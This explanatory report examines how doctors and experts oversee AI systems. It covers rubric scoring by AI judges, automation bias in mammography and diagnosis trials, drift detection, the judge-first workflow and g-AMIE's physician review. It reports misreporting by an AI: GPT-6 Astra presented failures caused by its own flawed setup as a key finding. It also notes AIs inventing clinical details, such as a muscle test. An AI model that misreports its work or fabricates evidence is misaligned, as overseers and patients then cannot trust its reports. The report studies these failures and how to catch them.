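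In another test, the researchers corrupted the information that the health agent received and checked whether RubricsTree gave its answers a lower score. When they replaced true readings, such as blood pressure, with false ones, the score fell in at least 97% of cases for every type of question. When they removed important instructions, such as a clinician's constraints or safety guidance, it fell in only 63% to 76% of cases. Random variation alone could lower the score in up to about half of cases. So the AI judge was much better at detecting answers based on false information than answers affected by missing instructions.

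RubricsTree's engineering also includes clinical decisions that are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues divide each branch's weight equally among the branches below it, to avoid the biases of setting weights by hand. In a small tree with two main branches, one with ten checks and the other with two, each check on the first branch counts for 5% of the score and each check on the second for 25%. If "tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance" is on the first branch, it counts for a fifth as much as "quotes the step count correctly" on the second. The experts helped decide the tree's structure, but somebody would have to show them how it affects the weights. Zhang and colleagues also note that the model that selects the checks can leave out a rare but safety-critical one, and a doctor who reads only the final score wouldn't know.

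Experts sometimes revise a drafted rubric instead of writing one from scratch. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), an AI research tool from OpenAI drafted the criteria from the scientific literature. Ten experts, five in medicine and the others in cosmology and psychology, then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined the list. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

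This could mean that the drafts were good, or that the experts read a plausible list with citations and approved most of it, as one would expect from research on automation bias. The 90% figure is consistent with both. Experts who change five criteria in a draft of 50 leave 90% of it intact. If those five were the only bad ones, the experts caught every error, but if the draft contained 15 bad ones, they missed at least ten. A team could test how well the experts catch errors by slipping a few criteria that it knows to be false into the draft and counting how many they remove. It could also ask one group of experts to write criteria before seeing the draft, which would show what the draft had left out.

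T-FIX is designed to score whether a model's explanation uses the reasons an expert would use. In one example, two models correctly predict that a patient has a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One model cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians wouldn't prioritise. The other cites a temperature of 102°F (about 39°C) and a fast heart rate, which they would. An engineer who counts correct predictions would rate the two models equally, but a doctor would trust the second more because a model that relies on irrelevant details may fail on the next patient.

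The scoring doesn't penalize omissions, though. An AI judge splits the explanation into claims, gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on how well it matches an expert criterion, and takes the average. An explanation that makes one good point and ignores a dangerously low blood pressure can therefore get full marks, because the average includes only the claims the model made. This is clear from the formula but hard to see from the list of criteria, so doctors who had approved every criterion could still be surprised by the scores.

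### Expert grades and benchmark scores

Engineers also often choose the model, and they tend to compare benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models that do well on benchmarks can also do its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models by the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, with about as much context as a new employee would get.

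In that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. So a firm that picks a top-ranked model can still get work that isn't good enough to use.

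Hong and colleagues explain that the leaders' score of 65% in October was still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion might well accept it, but a researcher who looked at the setup would know that the finding was an artefact of the text limit.

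These tests are small and cover one organisation's work, and the graders may have been strict because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. The results give a hospital a reason to have its own radiologists grade candidate models on its own cases before buying one, but they don't show how well any of these models would write radiology reports. The hospital should also be wary of leaving the grading to AI judges, which, as Szymanski and colleagues note, have the same biases and limitations as the models they assess.

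### Noticing that errors have doubled

Software can get worse after a hospital has chosen and tested it, because patients, scanners or working methods change. Engineers call this drift. Suppose the software's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. A doctor who reviews 40 cases a week would expect two errors a week before the change and four after it. Even a doctor who catches every error would find it hard to tell this increase from chance. At the 5% rate, about one week in seven would bring four or more errors, and at the 10% rate, more than one week in five would bring two or fewer.

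If the hospital pooled a week's work from 50 such doctors, it would have 2,000 checked cases, and would expect 100 errors before the change and 200 after it. Chance alone typically moves the first figure by about ten in either direction, so 200 errors would leave no real doubt. Even 220 cases or so would be enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% nine times out of ten, if the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. But a single doctor would need more than five weeks to see 220 cases, and would have to keep a careful count.

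To find out how many errors doctors miss, a hospital has to take a random sample of cases, including ones where the doctor accepted the draft, and have someone establish the right answer. The hospital's records already show how often doctors override the software, but that number can stay the same while missed errors rise. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 2,000 cases and doctors catch 60% of them, so they correct 60 and miss 40. If the error rate then doubles while the doctors come to rely on the software more and catch only 30%, they again correct 60 but miss 140.

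A total can also hide drift that affects only some patients. If 200 of the 2,000 scans come from a new scanner and the error rate doubles only on those, the expected total rises from 100 to 110, well within chance variation. For the new scanner alone, errors rise from 10 to 20, which is clearly unusual. An engineer can make this comparison in minutes, but has to think of it first. Testing every possible grouping would produce false alarms, because with 50 groups and a 5% risk in each, two or three will look alarming by chance. The radiologists and the staff who operate the scanners know what has changed recently, so they can suggest which groups to check.

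Domain experts are also needed to interpret what the engineer finds. More errors may mean that the software has deteriorated, or that the hospital has opened a stroke unit and now receives harder cases. An error rate of 10% may be tolerable if the extra errors are false alarms that take a minute to dismiss, but not if they are missed bleeds. Switching the software off also carries a risk, because urgent scans would then wait in the ordinary queue.

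The doctor who reviews a case should therefore judge whether the draft fits the scan and makes sense for the patient, and decide what to do right now. It isn't reasonable to expect the same doctor to notice that the error rate has doubled, or to treat signed reports as evidence that it hasn't. A group that holds the pooled data and includes both engineers and clinicians should judge the error rate and decide on labels, thresholds and the criteria for an acceptable model. The group still depends on individual doctors to catch errors that are too strange or too rare to affect the rate. If the software reports a bleed on the left side of the brain and the scan shows it on the right, that one case justifies an investigation, and the radiologist needs a quick way to send it to people who can search for others like it.

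## Reviewing a finished AI answer: what experts miss and whether judging first helps

In the head-scan example, the doctor who opens a case has to judge whether a completed draft fits the scan. This is a final-output review, in which the expert sees only the finished answer, or sees it after the work behind it is complete. Researchers have measured how well doctors do this by planting wrong answers and counting how many the doctors miss. Some have also tested a popular remedy called judging first, in which the doctor records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes the doctor think about the case before there is an answer to accept.

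### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the patient's next step. Each mammogram came with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in this table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

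| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. All three groups also chose a wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right. By the break-even formula, review by the inexperienced readers would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than half the time, and review by the very experienced readers only if it were wrong more than about 28% of the time.

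A hospital shouldn't take these figures as its own catch rates. The suggestions didn't come from a working AI, and 30% of the last 40 were wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a product. It's unclear whether these conditions made the catch rates too high or too low. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so they might catch even fewer rare ones. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that real software makes. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that they suggest a hypothesis but don't establish it.

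AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment by a team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the 60 cases in the final test set, the tool missed a cancer in 14 and marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram in another 14.

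Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% when using the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less intently with the tool on, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detected cancers, so readers may also have seen some suspicious spots but dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

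On the false alarms, however, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% of those normal mammograms compared with 21% alone. The tool marks any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and displays the score, so readers can see when a marked region scored low. On one normal mammogram with scores of 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious alone, but only two did with the tool. A low score may have reassured them. The readers still got most of these normal mammograms wrong, and since everyone read unaided first, practice could account for some of the change.

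Experience seems to help most with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When AI software raised a false alarm, the share of these scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group had only 30 readings, but the pattern makes sense. An expert who knows what a harmless vessel looks like can examine the spot flagged by a false alarm and dismiss it, but when the software misses something, there is no flagged spot to examine.

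### An AI that kept getting worse

These experiments measured how readers respond to individual wrong suggestions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what doctors do when the software gets steadily worse. Its 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The screen showed two visual displays of the sound and, at some point, the AI's recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation.

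They then set the recommendations so that the AI was right on 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of the sounds in four successive blocks of ten. Half of the sounds in each block were normal, so in the third block the AI was no better than chance. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while the other half answered first and could revise after seeing it.

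Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The judging-first group's first answers, given without the AI, did not get significantly worse from block to block. So the sounds were not getting harder, and the doctors had not lost the ability to hear murmurs. In the first block, doctors with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unassisted doctors. The combination never matched the better of the AI alone and unassisted doctors, much as Vaccaro and colleagues had found across many experiments.

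Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the doctors' 58% accuracy there means they corrected 58% of the errors. Accepting all the AI's answers would have corrected none, but guessing at random would have corrected about 50%, because the questions were yes-or-no.

Few participants realised that the AI had broken down, even though it went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. This was a far bigger change than the doubling from 5% to 10% that a single doctor can't detect. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

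Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few to settle that. Participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room, without a patient to examine. The decline was also steeper and steadier than most real malfunctions would be. It always ran in the same direction, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of time.

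The mismatched pictures make the last block especially hard to interpret, since either the useless advice or the confusing display could have lowered accuracy. The judging-first group's unassisted baseline answers help a little, because they stayed accurate with the same mismatched pictures on the screen. The mismatch alone therefore doesn't explain why the same people's final answers were worse, although it may have made them more willing to accept the advice.

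### Faulty advice from a language model

A heart-sound classifier gives a one-word answer, but a language model can also give reasons, and those reasons can be false. One test case in a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that the AI diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the information given to the physicians.

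*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

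Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the faulty advice did no harm in the other three, the physicians who received it would have to have diagnosed about 62% of the faulty cases correctly to average 76.1%. The drop in accuracy in those cases would then be about twice as large as the averages suggest, though the physicians still got most of the diagnoses right. Because everyone in the trial took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that faulty advice can still mislead doctors who have taken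 such a course.

Reaching the right diagnosis is also easier than noticing every falsehood. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements that GPT-4o had made up in simulated medical encounters. About one in eight clinicians found none, and detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. A physician who correctly diagnoses myasthenia gravis may never notice that the AI invented a muscle test, which matters if the test stays in the patient's file.

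### Why doctors give way

One explanation is anchoring, in which people who see a number or an answer before they judge tend to stay close to it. A radiologist who reads "no acute haemorrhage" before looking at the scan starts from that answer and looks for reasons to reject it. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because the radiologist will more readily notice evidence that supports the answer.

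Doctors can hold on to an AI's label even when they see outcome data that contradict it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports on an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI had labeled patients with an invented disease as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment. The treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective for patients labeled "high" and moderately effective for the others. Viñas explains this as a causal illusion, the belief that two things are causally connected when they are not.

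Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, however, because the judging-first group in the heart-sound experiment formed its own opinions before any advice appeared and still abandoned correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led doctors to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

Suppose a doctor alone is right on 75% of heart sounds, the AI really is right on 96%, and their errors are independent. The AI is then right and the doctor wrong in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25), while the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and eight times out of nine it is the AI. A doctor who believes the 96% figure therefore has good reason to defer to the AI almost every time they disagree.

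In the third block, the AI was right only half the time. By the same calculation, only the AI would be right in 12.5% of cases and only the doctor in 37.5%, so the doctor would be right in three out of four disagreements. Deferring to the AI had become a bad policy, but nothing on the screen indicated that the doctor should change it.

The number of disagreements could have served as a warning, since for this invented doctor they would rise from about three in ten sounds in the first block to seven or eight in ten in the last. But a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent machine could conclude either that the machine has got worse or that his or her own judgment is poorer than expected. In the judging-first group, participants became less confident in their unassisted answers, although these were as accurate as before, which suggests that at least some of them wrongly doubted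 themselves.

Schlicker and colleagues found that this self-confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI. Self-confidence was significantly lower by the third block, but trust was not until the fourth. This finding is exploratory, and the two drops were about the same size. Across both groups, confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Remarkably, trust was still at the neutral midpoint in a block where the AI was wrong about everything.

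Persuasive explanations also cause reviewers to miss errors. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The explanations were equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong, so they made the students trust it more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

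*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second trial, tested whether more accurate information about the AI would reduce misplaced trust in it. The 72 physicians again had AI training and six written cases, this time with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

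The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the true gain could be very small. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. I suspect the traffic light helped more, because it warns the physician about a specific case, while an overall accuracy figure applies equally to every disagreement.

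The rating can also fail because models from different companies tend to make some of the same errors, as Shi and colleagues found, so three models can all approve a fourth one's mistake. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. If all the models shared a natural error, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than seeing no light.

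### Does judging first help?

Judging first should weaken anchoring, because the doctor has an independent answer to compare with the machine's. It could also backfire, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it even against good advice.

In the heart-sound experiment, judging first brought no visible benefit. Averaged over all four blocks, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52.1% right and those who saw the AI first got 64.6%, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The pattern across blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the last block alone is weak evidence that judging first made participants less accurate. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely.

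*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two sequences using a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis from the start. The others wrote their own answers using ordinary resources, pasted them into the system with the case, and then chose whether to revise them. In both workflows, the system could also summarise where physician and AI agreed and disagreed.

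Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they judged the case first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores were well above the 75% that the judge-first group reached before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

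Judging first didn't improve accuracy in either trial. The trials differed on whether the AI's advice helped, most likely because the quality of that advice differed. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually improved. In the judging-first group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Because anchoring on a good answer helps, a trial with a mostly correct AI can make the AI-first sequence look better without showing how it performs when the AI is wrong.

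The judging-first workflow in the trial mentioned earlier also had a flaw. When the AI answered second, it often repeated all of the physician's diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. A fairer test of judging first would hide the physician's answer from the AI.

The one good result for judging first comes from outside medicine. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom problems. For each problem, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's choices, and the other half contained an error in professional-sounding language. The table shows the results alongside those of the two medical trials.

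| Trial and advice | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block: all advice wrong | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| Everett and colleagues: no planted errors | 82% | 85% |
| Yan: misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Yan: correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did clearly better than those who saw the advice first, and about as well as a third group that had no AI. They copied the misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw it first. When the advice was correct, there was no significant difference. Yan therefore found no clear sign that judging first made trainees resist correct advice, but the study was not large enough to rule out a modest drop in performance.

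Judging first helped trainee teachers but not doctors listening to heart sounds. This may be due to chance, because the groups in the heart-sound experiment were small. The advertised accuracy may also have mattered, since Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was right 96% of the time, while Yan's materials labelled the recommendations as AI-generated. The most interesting difference is that trainees recorded a plan and a reason, so they could go back to the written scenario and check which reason fitted it better, while doctors who had clicked "abnormal" could only replay the sound.

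If that is right, a hospital that adopts judging first should ask the radiologist to record more than "bleed" or "no bleed". Noting where the bleed is and why it looks like blood would give the radiologist something to compare with the draft. No trial described here has tested this with radiologists, and results from trainee teachers answering multiple-choice questions may not apply in a hospital.

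### Other reasons to record a first judgment

Judging first gives a hospital a record of the doctor's unassisted judgment that it can't otherwise get, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues had an unassisted baseline only because one group answered before seeing the AI. Yan could likewise count harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, only among trainees who had judged first. Those trainees made a harmful change in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice and a helpful change in 19.5% of cases with correct advice. In an AI-first workflow, a hospital can't tell from a wrong final answer whether the AI's advice caused the mistake or the doctor would have made it anyway.

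The record can also include the reason for a change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Residents who changed a category sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. The first kind of revision is useful to a hospital because the radiologist has looked at the image again, while a revision based on trust alone adds no independent check of the AI's opinion.

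Schlicker and colleagues raise the possibility that judging first may help doctors keep their skills, because they go on making diagnoses themselves, but didn't test it. The closest evidence is a study of Chinese medical students that Bihorac describes. A week after the researchers withdrew the AI tools, 24.6% of students whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from an AI and 9% of those who had worked alone. This supports making people reason, but it also suggests that they learn little from an unaided attempt if nobody responds to it. The result is weak evidence of how a radiologist's skills would change over five years, because it comes from one hard case a week later.

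Patients also seem to like having the physician judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had first made an independent assessment. In their explanations, they described this order as protection against over-reliance. That confidence may be misplaced, given the evidence from the heart-sound experiment.

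Despite these benefits, judging first may take longer. Everett and colleagues measured 688 seconds per case when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did. The difference was significant only after they excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, which widened it to 92 seconds. Experts may also dislike judging first. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that advice given after a judgment makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten the professional identity of senior experts in particular.

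A hospital that mainly wants the record could ask its radiologists to judge a random sample of scans, say one in 20, before seeing the software's answer. That would show how often the software changes their minds, and in which direction, and would take only a small part of the extra time. It would do much less to keep them in practice, and it would add no protection for the other 19 scans.

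## Giving the reviewer something that can be checked

A radiologist who has recorded a first opinion still has to decide what to do when the software's answer differs. That decision is much easier if the radiologist can look at something besides that answer. What a hospital shows next to a draft may therefore matter as much as when it shows the draft.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

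*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In its clearest example, an AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems in computer science are similar in that finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

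How much time this saves depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose doing the work takes T minutes, checking it takes t minutes, and a share e of the outputs is wrong. A person who checks everything and redoes the wrong outputs spends t + eT minutes per case on average. This saves time only if

t < (1 − e)T

If the work takes ten minutes and the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a two-minute check brings the average down to three minutes, while a nine-minute check saves nothing. This calculation assumes that the check finds every error. In practice, a busy reviewer may skip a nine-minute check.

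Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from published studies by whether the AI's explanation allowed people to verify its answer. In 24 of them it didn't, usually because it only showed which features had influenced the AI. People with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in only three of those 24 tasks, and in those three they had also done so when given just the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, people with the AI outperformed both. These results call for some caution because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and only five tasks allowed verification.

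Verification stops working when the AI answers that the maze has no path, because it has no line to draw and a person must search the maze to confirm the answer. Head-scan software has the same problem. A radiologist can check a marked bleed by looking at that spot, but must read the whole scan to check a finding of "no acute haemorrhage".

Many documents contain both kinds of claims. Suppose an AI system writes a discharge letter for a hospital patient. The letter states that the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day, with a link to the prescription. A doctor can check this in seconds, because the evidence is next to the claim, the prescription settles the right answer, and there is no need to read the rest of the letter. The letter also states that the patient is well enough to go home. That depends on the examination, the test results and who is at home to help, and two good doctors might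 disagree. Checking it properly takes nearly as long as making the decision.

Software can split a long text into claims that a reviewer can check separately. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a system that matches individual facts in a summary with the testimony. It cites a study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. Neither result shows that the experts caught more errors. Links from the summary to the testimony can't show what the summary left out, so a reviewer also needs links from each important fact in the testimony to the place where the summary mentions it.

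### Evidence or more explanation

A language model can easily explain every answer, but the explanation is more claims by the same model. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Some had only the full document, while others also got passages a search tool had retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and become worse at detecting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks. For complex ones, people may be more accurate with the whole document, presumably because the search tool can miss the passage that contradicts the answer.

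*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that justifications can do this better only if suitable information is added from outside the model. Explanations can still raise accuracy without such information, if they persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous. Every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI.

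*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

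Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They also did 7.2 points better than those given only a diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those given a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong advice only weakly support this conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step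 format, but the format had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all formats.

Radiologists did worst with the list when the advice was wrong. They followed a wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from considering others. These figures are uncertain because each group saw only four to seven cases with a wrong first diagnosis, and the cases differed between groups. They still suggest that hospitals shouldn't assume a longer answer is easier to check.

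### An AI interview with a physician's review

Google's g-AMIE gives the reviewer both a source and a familiar structure. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because this version may ask questions but may not give individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE works and reports a test of it in simulated consultations.

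g-AMIE chats with the patient by text. It first takes a general history, then asks questions to help distinguish between the likely diagnoses. At the end, it summarises the patient's answers and asks for corrections. A second AI agent screens every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can have a reply revised up to three times. A third agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: the patient's own account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and plan.

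The patient gets this message only after a physician has approved it. The physician's screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen, and all wanted the SOAP format and access to the transcript.

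The transcript makes some parts of the note much easier to check than others. In one case, g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who compares the note with the transcript can find the missing symptom and see that the argument against an inflamed gallbladder fails. But the transcript can't show which diagnosis is right. It also won't contain the answer to a question g-AMIE never asked, so the physician has to notice the omission.

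In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to withhold medical advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the notes before and after the reviewers' edits.

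| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE's drafts were clearly better, but the review did little to improve them. The edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could partly be regression towards the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also had no specific training for the task, and may have edited with other readers in mind than the raters did, such as the patient or the billing department.

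The edits did improve the follow-up plans, although they tended to make the recommended tests worse. According to a qualitative analysis, reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misreported. This roughly fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a physician can compare a made-up detail with the transcript but has no such source for the right diagnosis. Many other edits simply shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. This makes a note quicker to read but leaves the next doctor less to check.

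The approval rate is a poor measure of how good the decisions were. Reviewers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Either the reviewers let faulty messages through or the two groups of physicians disagreed about what a good message is. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which explanation is right or what share of errors the reviewers caught.

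Physicians spent about 40% less time on the review than on a full text consultation in an earlier study of AMIE. If every patient whose message the reviewer didn't approve then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

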